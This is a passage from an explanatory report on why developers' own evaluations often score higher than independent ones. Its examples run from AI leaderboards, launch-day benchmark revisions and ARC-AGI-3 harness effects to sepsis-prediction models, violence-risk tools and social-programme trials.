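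Singh and colleagues also reported much larger gains in a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. They give the gain as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

Arena replied that the simulation's result depended on a spread of scores the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. In Arena's own simulation, testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each inflated the score by about 11 points. Arena added that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test models under them, and that Cohere had itself tested nine such models in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI.

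In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, the operators say that when a developer picks its top-scoring version, part of that version's lead is luck, which fades as new votes arrive. The rest reflects real differences in quality, and the operators argue that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. Suppose the true scores of ten versions have a standard deviation of 10 points, and chance adds error with the same standard deviation. The top scorer can be expected to score about 22 points above the average version, and half of that lead should remain in a fresh set of votes.

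Arena's operators are right that only the part of the gain due to luck is a statistical error. Their estimate of 11 points also fits the size of the random error much better than a gain of 100 points does. But the part due to real differences between versions can still mislead a buyer, because it reflects which version Arena's voters like best. A rival who entered only one version could not pick the voters' favorite, and the version that wins votes may not be the one on sale.

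In April 2025, for example, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that users were puzzled because they found the model worse than some ranked below it. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had customised to please human voters, and Meta had released a different version to the public. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this version was customised, and promised to add the public one. Collecting more votes would not have exposed the problem, because voters may really have liked the experimental version second best. Meta denied inflating its results, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" them.

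### What has changed on the leaderboard

Under its *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), LMArena began in May 2025 to label a model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived after release, but only if more than ten unreleased models had been tested in parallel. LMArena has since dropped the ten-model threshold. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 18, 2025, the site has marked the score of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive.

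The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also address the Llama 4 problem. To get a score at launch for a model that is not yet generally available, a developer must confirm in writing that it will release the same model that was tested. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the released version. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired, as Singh and colleagues had asked.

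Arena has not adopted their two main proposals, which were to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a developer can test at once, for example to three. Developers can still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw any they dislike. Arena doesn't state whether votes from before the release count towards the final score. If they do, any advantage from luck shrinks slowly. A version that gained 20 points by luck from its first 1,000 votes would still have about 7 of them after 2,000 more. Arena also has more at stake than it did in 2025, because its paid evaluations for AI companies and other businesses were bringing in $100 million a year by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*).

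### The revised figures for GPT-6 Astra

Readers of a launch announcement normally see one number per test and don't learn how many others the company could have used. OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 was an exception, because an internet archive saved several versions of the page. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared them:

| Test | Model | First saved page, 2:23 p.m. | About 5:20 p.m. | Next evening |
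|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Anthropic's Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 in mathematics went from about 10 points to 20 and then to 15, while Astra's score stayed the same.

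An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. The spokesperson said the company had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. That explanation fits some of the changes. For example, OpenAI raised Sol's score on its internal version of a hacking test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then considered reversing the change because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. Random variation of a few points does not easily explain the 10-point fall in Fable's mathematics score, though a different setting or source might.

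Not all of OpenAI's revisions favored Astra. The company restored the less flattering hallucination rate within about a day, and two Anthropic models gained nearly 2 points each on a health benchmark. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late changes, since the model and the test's settings are often still changing in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to report what changed whenever they revise a score.

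Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, were more suspicious. They pointed out that a company can quickly re-run tests under different conditions to get better numbers, and that OpenAI's technical document did not even give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Without that number, nobody outside the company can calculate a standard error and judge whether 4.2% and 2% differ by more than chance would explain.

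OpenAI does disclose one form of selection. It notes on the launch page that each score is the best result across settings for how long the model reasons. If five settings worked equally well and their errors were independent, the maximum would be about 1.2 standard errors too high. More reasoning usually helps, so part of the advantage is real, as with the better versions on Arena.

### Pre-registration for AI tests

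Pre-registration limits this kind of choice by fixing the tests, settings and rule for picking the final figure before anyone knows the results. A developer might commit to ten named benchmarks, one harness and the average of five runs. It could still choose benchmarks that suit its model, but readers would notice if it dropped the ones that went badly.

Preregistration is harder to enforce in AI than in medicine. A drug trial has to recruit patients over months, which is difficult to hide. A benchmark run may take only hours on a company's own computers, so a developer could run the test privately, see the score and then register the plan.

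An outside team can avoid this by registering a test before the model is available. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses a problem in studies that use language models, where researchers can try many prompts and settings until one gives the result they want. The team tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, registered the whole procedure on March 25, 2026, and then applied it to six models released afterwards. The first, Grok 4.20, served as the confirmatory test. Its final release came after registration, but Arena's changelog lists beta versions from February 2026, so people could already try an early form of the model.

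Other researchers have pre-registered audits of AI evaluation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, registered its analysis plan and listed its departures from it. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) froze its plan on October 3, 2026, and disclosed that three of the 13 training runs in one experiment were done before that date, so readers can give those three less weight. CAISI's commitment to a fixed set of benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 was less formal.

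As of October 2025, the venues that publish AI research did not require pre-registration, according to *Reproducibility* (2025). The paper recommends requiring it, while acknowledging that it can lengthen projects and add stress. Some reporting standards now encourage pre-registration. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), for example, includes an item for whether the designers of an evaluation publicly registered their plan before building the evaluation.

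For tests of dangerous abilities, the important thing to settle in advance is how to interpret the results. A company whose model scores higher than expected on a biology test may be tempted to decide afterwards that the test was too easy to matter. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, requires developers to at least state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered that interpretation in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. Registering with a third party suits tests whose details would be risky to publish.

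Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends pre-registering the kinds of harm, the failure rate the test should be able to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria. The paper treats independent evaluation as a separate reform, because a developer with a conflict of interest can pre-register a weak test and follow the plan perfectly.

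A planned study also has to be published whatever its result. Under a model called Registered Reports, which more than 300 journals had adopted or offered by late 2021, reviewers judge a study before it begins, and the journal makes a preliminary decision to publish based on the question and methods. This removes the filter in the reading example, because the decision doesn't depend on whether the trial succeeds.

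A team that fixes every detail of its evaluation in advance may publish a score below what a new model can do, because a prompt or harness that worked well on older models can suit the new one badly. One remedy is to register a procedure for tuning the prompt on separate practice questions, with the same amount of tuning for every model.

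## How skill in running the product changes the result

An outside evaluator may get a lower result than the developer by running the product less well. A reading programme helps less if teachers skip half the lessons, and an AI model scores lower if the software around it keeps deleting its notes. In such cases the developer's figure fairly reflects what the product can do, while the lower one may be closer to what an ordinary buyer gets.

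### The cynical view and the high fidelity view

Petrosino and Soydan (2005) found that programmes to prevent reoffending had large effects in their developers' studies and none in independent ones. Manuel Eisner set out two possible reasons for this difference, which Sherman and Strang summarise in their 2009 reply to him, *Testing for Analysts' Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments*. On the cynical view, developers have a financial or ideological interest in success and analyse their data in ways that favour it. On the high fidelity view, developers get better results because they make sure staff deliver the programme correctly.

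If poor delivery explains why independent trials find smaller effects than developers' own trials, the gap should disappear among trials with equally good delivery. Within an independent trial, the sites that follow the programme most closely should also get the best results. If bias causes the gap, it should remain even among trials with equally good delivery, but shrink when the developers run the programme and outsiders analyse the results.

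Eisner compared four programmes: Reconnecting Youth (group sessions for teenagers at high risk of drug use), Project ALERT (drug-prevention lessons), the Olweus anti-bullying programme, and Triple P (training in parenting skills). In all four, the developers reported good results, but independent evaluators found much smaller effects or none.

Independent evaluators found that Reconnecting Youth increased harmful behaviour, and that the harm grew as staff followed the programme more closely. This is hard to reconcile with the high fidelity view, because better delivery should have helped if poor delivery was the problem. A likelier explanation is that high-risk teenagers influence each other when a programme brings them together. The developers' original study had no random assignment, and more people refused to join the programme group than the comparison group, so its good result may be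 partly due to who agreed to take part.

Project ALERT suggests the opposite. Classroom teachers taught it in the original trials, which found less smoking and marijuana use. The independent evaluators used outside adults, some paired with teenagers, and found no overall effect. A year later they reported that the programme did affect smoking and marijuana use in groups whose adult leaders were more conscientious, sociable and confident. These evaluators had no stake in the programme, but they published this analysis after finding no overall effect.

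Drug trials provide some of the best evidence for the cynical view. Pills take little skill to deliver, yet Oostrom found a sizeable advantage for the sponsor's drug in randomized trials. In education, Wolf and Harbatkin found that differences in how faithfully programs were carried out did not account for the larger effects on tests made by researchers or developers.

The best evidence for the high fidelity view is that programmes tend to work better when they are delivered well. In a 2008 review of more than 500 prevention studies, Durlak and DuPre concluded that well-delivered programmes had effects two to three times as large as badly delivered ones. Suppose a programme has an effect of 0.25 when staff deliver it well and 0.10 when they don't. If delivery is good in all of the developer's trials and in a third of the independent ones, the average effects are 0.25 and 0.15. The ratio,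 about 1.7, is the same as Wolf and colleagues found for school programmes, and in this example it arises without any bias. But nobody assigned sites at random to deliver well or badly, so part of the difference Durlak and DuPre found may come from other help that well-organised schools give their pupils.

Sherman and Strang add that developers may choose sites with visibly competent staff. Those staff would deliver the programme well in the developer's trial even if the developer had improved nothing, so a buyer with ordinary staff should not expect the same result.

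### When an independent test comes too early

The developer of the Nurse–Family Partnership, a US programme in which nurses visit low-income mothers at home, also replied to Eisner. He accepted that self-interest affects some research and that independent replication is necessary. But he argued that a programme with many parts takes years to refine, and that an early independent trial that finds no effect may end a programme that would have worked later.

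The developer's team began its first trial of the programme in 1977 and later spent four years raising $7 million from nine funders for the first phase of a second trial. Half the nurses quit midway through the second trial, but its results still resembled those of the first. Sites that adopt the programme must sign a contract to follow its standards. By 2009 the programme was running in 350 US counties, and the developer was still asking when an independent US evaluation would be a fair test.

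This argument is reasonable for a programme in development, but weaker for one that taxpayers already fund in hundreds of places. An independent trial of such a programme would measure what the public is paying for, including any faults in delivery. When researchers in Britain tested the local version, the results were disappointing, and its managers began testing changes to the programme (Axford, Berry and colleagues, 2020, *Promoting Learning from Null or Negative Results in Prevention Science Trials*). Poor delivery is one possible reason for the results, and another is that mothers in the comparison group could use Britain's ordinary midwives and health visitors.

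Axford and colleagues also warn that researchers often blame poor delivery only after seeing a bad result. These researchers usually support the explanation by showing that participants who got the full programme did better, but those participants might have done better anyway. Suppose a parenting course has no effect, and half the parents attend most sessions. If their children would have scored 0.2 standard deviations above average without the course, comparing them with the whole comparison group would wrongly suggest that the course had an effect of 0.2.

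The proper comparison is with families in the other group who *would* have attended. Nobody can identify them individually, but random assignment means that they make up about the same share of the comparison group. If the course does nothing for families who stay away, and families in the comparison group can't get it,

effect on attenders = overall effect ÷ share who attended

If half the families attended and the overall effect was 0.06, the estimated effect on those who came is 0.12. If the overall effect was zero, that estimate is also zero, however low attendance was.

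### Restorative justice trials

One way to separate the two views is to let developers run a programme while outsiders evaluate it. Sherman and Strang's 12 randomized trials of restorative justice conferences, in which an offender typically meets the victim to discuss how to repair the harm, come close to this. They designed or directed all 12, and their role varied by place. In the table, positive effects mean less reoffending over two years.

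| Trials | Who ran the programme | Who evaluated it | Average effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra (4) | Australian police, trained and assisted by Sherman and Strang | Sherman and Strang | 0.00 |
| Britain (7) | Sherman and Strang, with local services | Joanna Shapland's team | about 0.18 |
| Indianapolis (1) | A local team | The local team | 0.20 |

The eight trials with independent evaluators average 0.19, so the evaluation gap here is −0.19, meaning the developers reported worse results than the independent evaluators did. The difference is about two standard errors, only slightly more than chance would usually produce.

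Neither view fits these results well. The cynical view implies that Sherman and Strang should have found a benefit in Canberra. The high-fidelity view implies that their British trials should have beaten the one in Indianapolis, where Sherman had promoted the idea and arranged training but then stepped aside. Delivery may still have mattered, since according to Sherman and Strang, Canberra's police leadership kept changing, while the other sites were more stable and competent.

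The comparison has other weaknesses. The Canberra conferences replaced prosecution, whereas most of the British ones were added to the usual criminal process. In Canberra, arrests rose by more than 300% among Aboriginal offenders assigned to a conference. Sherman and Strang looked for such differences by race and reported them, but none of the independent evaluators reported looking for them.

The British evaluation was also less independent of the developers than it sounds. The government asked them to comment on a draft of the final report, and Sherman objected that it counted how many offenders were reconvicted instead of how many reconvictions they had. Shapland added the analysis Sherman preferred, which showed 27% fewer reconvictions across the seven trials, though no single trial's result was statistically significant. Almost none of this history appeared in the published reports,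 so a reviewer could not have used them to tell who was independent of whom.

Sherman and Strang argue that outside evaluators can be biased too, because they may enjoy bringing down a target, as a journalist or prosecutor may. Their example is a famous police patrol experiment in Kansas City, which covered only 15 patrol beats and found large differences in robbery that were not statistically significant. The reported conclusion was that patrols make no difference. This misled the field for almost two decades, until Sherman and a colleague ran a trial at 110 high-crime locations and found that they do. The case shows that an independent result can be wrong. It is weaker evidence that evaluators are hostile, because such a small trial could have misled well-meaning evaluators too.

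### The Triple P dispute

In 2014 Triple P's developer, Matthew Sanders, and his colleagues pooled studies of the programme and found an average effect of 0.525 on children's behaviour. Effects were modestly larger in studies with developer involvement, but the difference was no longer significant after they adjusted for other features of the studies.

Wilson, Marryat and Thompson, in *Innovation, research integrity, and change*, sorted the trials differently and reached a very different answer. Sanders's team had counted the developer as involved if he took any part in a study or advised on its design. Wilson and colleagues asked instead whether an author had a known financial interest, and they used only articles in peer-reviewed journals. The median effect was 0.553 in the 34 trials with a financial interest and 0.000 in the five without.

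Five trials are very few, and their effects range from −0.23 to 0.76. They also tested different things from most of the 34. Two tested the version for primary care and found effects of −0.23 and 0.12. A trial with a financial interest that tested a brief version in primary care found −0.09, which is no better. A third of the five, by Eisner and colleagues, tested Triple P on families in general and found an effect of zero. A similar trial with a financial interest found −0.16. The largest effect in the list, 2.50, comes from parents of children who were already defiant, and those children had more room to improve. Part of the drop from 0.55 to zero may therefore reflect which families got which version of the programme.

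Wilson and colleagues' point about disclosure is better supported. Eisner's group examined articles by developers with a known financial interest and found that only 11% of those on Triple P disclosed it properly, compared with 73% of those on another programme, Multi-Systemic Therapy. Readers could not have told from the articles which trials involved a developer. The comparison also lacks data on how well staff delivered each course, so it can't distinguish between the cynical view and the high fidelity view.

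### Research groups in software defect prediction

Results can depend on who does the work even when nobody is selling anything. In *Researcher Bias*, Shepperd, Bowes and Hall (2014) studied programs that learn to predict which parts of a piece of software contain faults. They gathered 600 results from 42 studies and estimated how much of the variation in accuracy was associated with each of several factors. The research group explained about 31% of the variation, while the learning algorithm, which most of these studies set out to compare, explained 1.3%.

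The 31% could mean that some teams are much better than others at getting an algorithm to work, as the high fidelity view would predict, or that teams favour their own methods. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2016 and offered another explanation, which is that research groups tend to reuse the same datasets and the same measurements of the code, such as its length. A group that always works with easy data will get good results whatever its skill. After they reduced this overlap, the research group affected results less than the choice of measurements did. The 31% is therefore better read as the combined effect of everything a group habitually does.

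### GPT-6 Astra with and without its memory

AI testing allows a cleaner comparison because an evaluator can run the same model on the same tasks and change only the harness. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation. A developer's skill at elicitation is often built into software and settings, which are easier to pass on to an outsider than the experience of a programme's founder.

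ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small two-dimensional games with no instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. To score 100%, it must finish every level in no more actions than a typical person who completed that level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for OpenAI's model from two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The other, the "provider adapter", uses features of OpenAI's service to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to summarise long histories.

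| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
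| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

ARC Prize, an outside organisation, ran both versions, so the usual headline comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% does not show a gap between a developer and an independent evaluator. The comparison also uses different effort levels, because it takes the best score from each harness. The difference is 36 points when both harnesses run at maximum effort and 45 points when both run at high effort.

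OpenAI had explained the problem about five weeks earlier, after its previous model did badly. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. With both faults fixed, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

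OpenAI argues that ChatGPT and its coding product Codex already use these settings, so a test without them measures something its customers don't use. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general settings fair if every customer can use them, but not a harness made for the benchmark. He said there is a parity problem when companies use different settings, but he can accept it "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

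The 62.7% score is useful for comparing Astra with other companies' models when all of them get the same plain interface. The 99.9% score is closer to the most Astra can do on these games, and to what a customer gets from a product that keeps the model's reasoning. A business whose software discards that reasoning between requests should expect a result closer to 62.7%.

Mixing the two kinds of score causes more trouble than using either alone. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports of Astra's launch, including TNW's own, made the mistake of comparing its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Under that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. TNW also reports that OpenAI's draft for journalists gave Astra's score as 98.6%. OpenAI's published announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9%. Those are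 ARC Prize's figures for maximum and high effort respectively, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the better of the two.

By December 2026, the choice of harness could change which model came first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the standard scores below and two of the adapter scores. The adapter score for Fable 5.2 is from ARC Prize's results list, which doesn't name the harness, but the score is too high to be the standard score.

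| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Under the standard harness, Fable leads by 11 points and Gemini is more than 30 points behind it. With adapters, Fable trails by 2 points and Gemini is level with Fable. This test therefore gives a buyer who plans to use each company's own tools little reason to prefer any of the three.

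### Outsiders who get more from a model than its maker

The developer isn't always the most skilled at running its own product. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness, compared with 38.3% in OpenAI's own set-up. Two Anthropic models together reached about 99%.

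Some of that comes from Zeng and colleagues rerunning every game that scored below 80, using another model or a higher effort setting, and keeping the better score. Their harness also suits games with hidden rules, and Chollet would presumably rule it out. The result is good evidence of what Sol can do on these games with expert help, but weak evidence of what a customer will get from Sol on other work.

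Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, reported a score of 99.95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, against an official score of 30.16%. Strands is independent of Anthropic, but the harness was its own product, so this was an outside evaluation of the model but a developer evaluation of the harness.

### Prompts, suppliers and the case of o3

Smaller choices, such as the prompt, also affect results. For GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that CAISI assessed in 2026, a prompt supplied by the developer, Z.ai, changed mathematics scores by 5 to 10%. Evaluators should use that prompt if they want to measure the best the model can do, but leave it out if they want to measure what most people get, because few customers will paste in a special instruction. Evaluators who rank models should give every developer the same chance to supply a prompt.

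A well-known dispute from 2025 involved the model itself as well as its settings. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research organisation that built the benchmark, tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. OpenAI's score came from 180 problems and Epoch's from 290, so the difference is about four standard errors, which is too large to be explained by chance.

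Several other things could explain the gap between the 25% and 10% scores. OpenAI may have used a stronger harness and more computation, the two sets of problems were different, and the o3 that went on sale was not the version from December. OpenAI achieved the 25% in its own laboratory, while the 10% was much closer to the performance a customer could buy. OpenAI has since reported 98% for Astra on the benchmark's hardest tier.

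Independent evaluators also make plain mistakes. Epoch AI describes how much can go wrong in the setup that connects a benchmark to a model. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests fixing faults in real software, changing the harness (the software that runs the model on the test) moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. The developer MiniMax reported that its model's score on a customer-service test differed by 23 percentage points between its own connection to the model and the generic one that many evaluators use.

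Skill in running the model matters less on simple question-and-answer tests. Epoch tried different prompts and settings with one of OpenAI's open models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that could be due to chance with so few questions. Developers' scores on that test also match independent scores.

Many evaluators run open models through companies that rent out computing, and Epoch found that some of these companies cut answers short or returned empty ones. Amazon's service never received the instruction about how hard a model should reason, so the model did equally well at all three effort levels. If an evaluator marks cut-off or empty answers as wrong, the independent score will be too low, and readers will mistake a connection fault for exaggeration by the developer. In a test of dangerous abilities, the same fault could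 make a model look safer than it is.

Epoch advises evaluators to use one standard harness when they want to compare models, and leading products such as Anthropic's Claude Code when they want to know what the best systems can do. Before trusting a new connection, evaluators usually try to reproduce a score they already know. They can do this only if the developer has published a score and the settings used to get it.

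## What happens with new sites, new users and new questions

A product may do worse on another hospital's patients, or on questions a model has never seen, even when an outside evaluator reproduces the developer's score. One reason is that a predictive model fits the data it was built on, including patterns that exist only there. Another is that developers tend to start at sites where the product works well.

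For the simplest kind of model, a linear formula with p predictors fitted to n cases, statisticians can calculate the first effect:

average squared error on the original cases = σ² × (1 − p/n)

average squared error on new cases = σ² × (1 + p/n)

Here σ² is the variation that no model could predict. With 20 predictors and 200 patients, the error is 0.9σ² on the patients used to fit the model and 1.1σ² on new patients, which is 22% higher even if the new patients come from the same hospital. With hundreds of thousands of patients, this difference almost vanishes.

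A model can learn patterns that hold only where its data was collected, and more data from the same place doesn't remove them. If nurses at one hospital order a certain blood test only when they are worried, a model trained there will count having the test as a danger sign. It will raise false alarms at a hospital that gives everyone the test. External validation, which means testing a model on people or sites whose data wasn't used to build it, is meant to catch such problems.

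### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose medical-records software runs in more than half of US hospitals, sells a model that regularly recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic built the first version using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

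The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a patient who gets sepsis has a higher risk score than one who doesn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the university's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays and missed 67% of the sepsis cases. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one case.

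Epic and the Michigan team measured different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted. One of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

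A later study at the same hospital shows how much the timing matters. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes results for 77,000 adults:

| Predictions counted | AUC |
|---|---|
| All predictions during the stay | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before anyone ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

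The first figure is higher than any that Epic reported, so the move to a new hospital may not have hurt the model's performance at all. The choice of which predictions to count could explain the whole gap. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up signs of the doctors' own suspicions, such as orders for tests and treatment. The 0.53 is the relevant figure for a hospital that wants a warning before its doctors notice anything.

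### Epic's second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. The company reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. To compare the systems, the study set each one's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

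| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold (score out of 100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This time there is no gap in the developer's favour. Two of the independent results are above Epic's range, and the lowest is just under it. The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 in the same study, so the newer model is better.

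Results vary more between sites than between Epic and outside evaluators. Michigan and Oregon contributed only large referral hospitals with complicated patients, who tended to develop sepsis later in their stays. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting infections that patients already have when they arrive. The sites' thresholds also differ. At Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases.

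All four systems had tuned the model on their own earlier patients, so these are not quite tests at new sites. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice to leave out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available. That removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

The alerts remain a burden because staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 of them for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours. At Michigan, the new version caught 60% of sepsis cases, compared with 33% for the old one, but 13% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, hardly more than the 12% in 2021.

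Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the second version without local tuning on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026). The model ran in the background, and staff did not see its alerts. With one score per stay, the AUC was 0.86, which matches Epic's figures. When they judged predictions hour by hour, the AUC for the same patients was 0.62.

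The first method overstates the model's performance. For patients who developed sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it uses the highest score of the whole stay, but half of those patients left within five hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm. The model raised 6 false alerts for every true one by the first method and 24 by the second.

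The hourly method is strict in its own way, because it compares a model's predictions only with its other predictions for the same hour of a stay. Most of the sepsis cases began within 12 hours of arrival, and a model gets no credit for reflecting that pattern. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions without separating the hours, and got AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon. Local tuning may also account for some of that difference. Tuttle and colleagues conclude that neither method fully solves the problem.

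### How often medical AI does worse elsewhere

Most medical models never get an external test. In *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025) found 572 studies of models that predict when intensive-care patients will deteriorate. Only 84 (14.7%) tested the model at a hospital that did not supply the original data.

The AUC was 0.037 lower on average at the new hospitals. It fell by more than 0.05 in about half of cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. The largest fall was 0.391 and the largest rise was 0.140. The AUC can rise because patients at some hospitals are easier to tell apart.

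The same researchers often ran both tests, so these drops are not evidence of developer bias. When a study had tried several algorithms, the reviewers recorded the one that did best on the original data. Results selected for being high usually shrink when tested again, which accounts for some of the drop. The range of hospitals is also narrow, since two public US datasets, MIMIC and eICU, appear in 83% of the externally validated studies.

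AI that looks for fractures in CT scans shows a similar pattern. Husarek, Fuchss and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, pooled 44 studies. The software missed 6% of fractures on test scans from the developers' own hospitals or research groups and 15% on scans from elsewhere. False alarms were about equally common on both kinds of scan. An AUC or overall accuracy figure might not have shown that only one type of error got worse.

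Developers can still run external tests themselves. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, which covers software for analysing eye images, reports that only 38% of 131 studies were independent of the manufacturer.

### Violence risk tools tested by their designers

Psychiatrists and prison services use checklists to judge how likely a person is to commit violence. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) compared studies of nine such tools that had a designer of the tool as an author with studies that did not. It covered 104 samples with 30,165 people and left out the samples that designers had used to calibrate the tools, so both groups of studies tested the tools on new people.

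The diagnostic odds ratio was 6.22 in the designers' studies and 3.08 in the independent ones. This ratio is the odds that someone who later offended had been rated moderate or high risk, divided by the same odds for someone who did not offend. If a tool rated half of the non-offenders as moderate or high risk, it would give that rating to 86% of the offenders at the designers' ratio and 75% at the independent ratio.

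Only 12 of the samples came from designers. When Singh, Grann and Fazel counted only "high risk" as a positive result and grouped moderate risk with low, they found no clear difference between designers and others. The finding therefore depends on which risk ratings count as positive.

Designers may report better results because they withhold poor ones, train their assessors better, or test a tool on the people and crimes it was made for. Three quarters of the designers' samples concerned violent offences only, against 42% of the independent samples. Adjusting for the type of offence and for people's age and ethnicity did not shrink the estimated difference, but it made the estimate too uncertain to rule out chance. Assessor training did not explain the difference either, though about two thirds of the samples had no record of such training.

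The designers of two of the tools had reviewed the same question in 2010 and concluded there was no such effect. Singh, Grann and Fazel object that this review reported no statistical test. They also found 25 studies in which a tool's designer or translator was an author, and none of those studies disclosed this as a conflict of interest.

### Where an energy programme started

Site selection can produce a large drop in results even when every trial is sound. The company Opower mails households a report comparing their electricity use with their neighbours'. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) uses results from 111 randomized trials of these reports with 8.6 million US households. The reports cut electricity use by about 1.7% at the first ten sites and by an average of 1.26% at the next 101.

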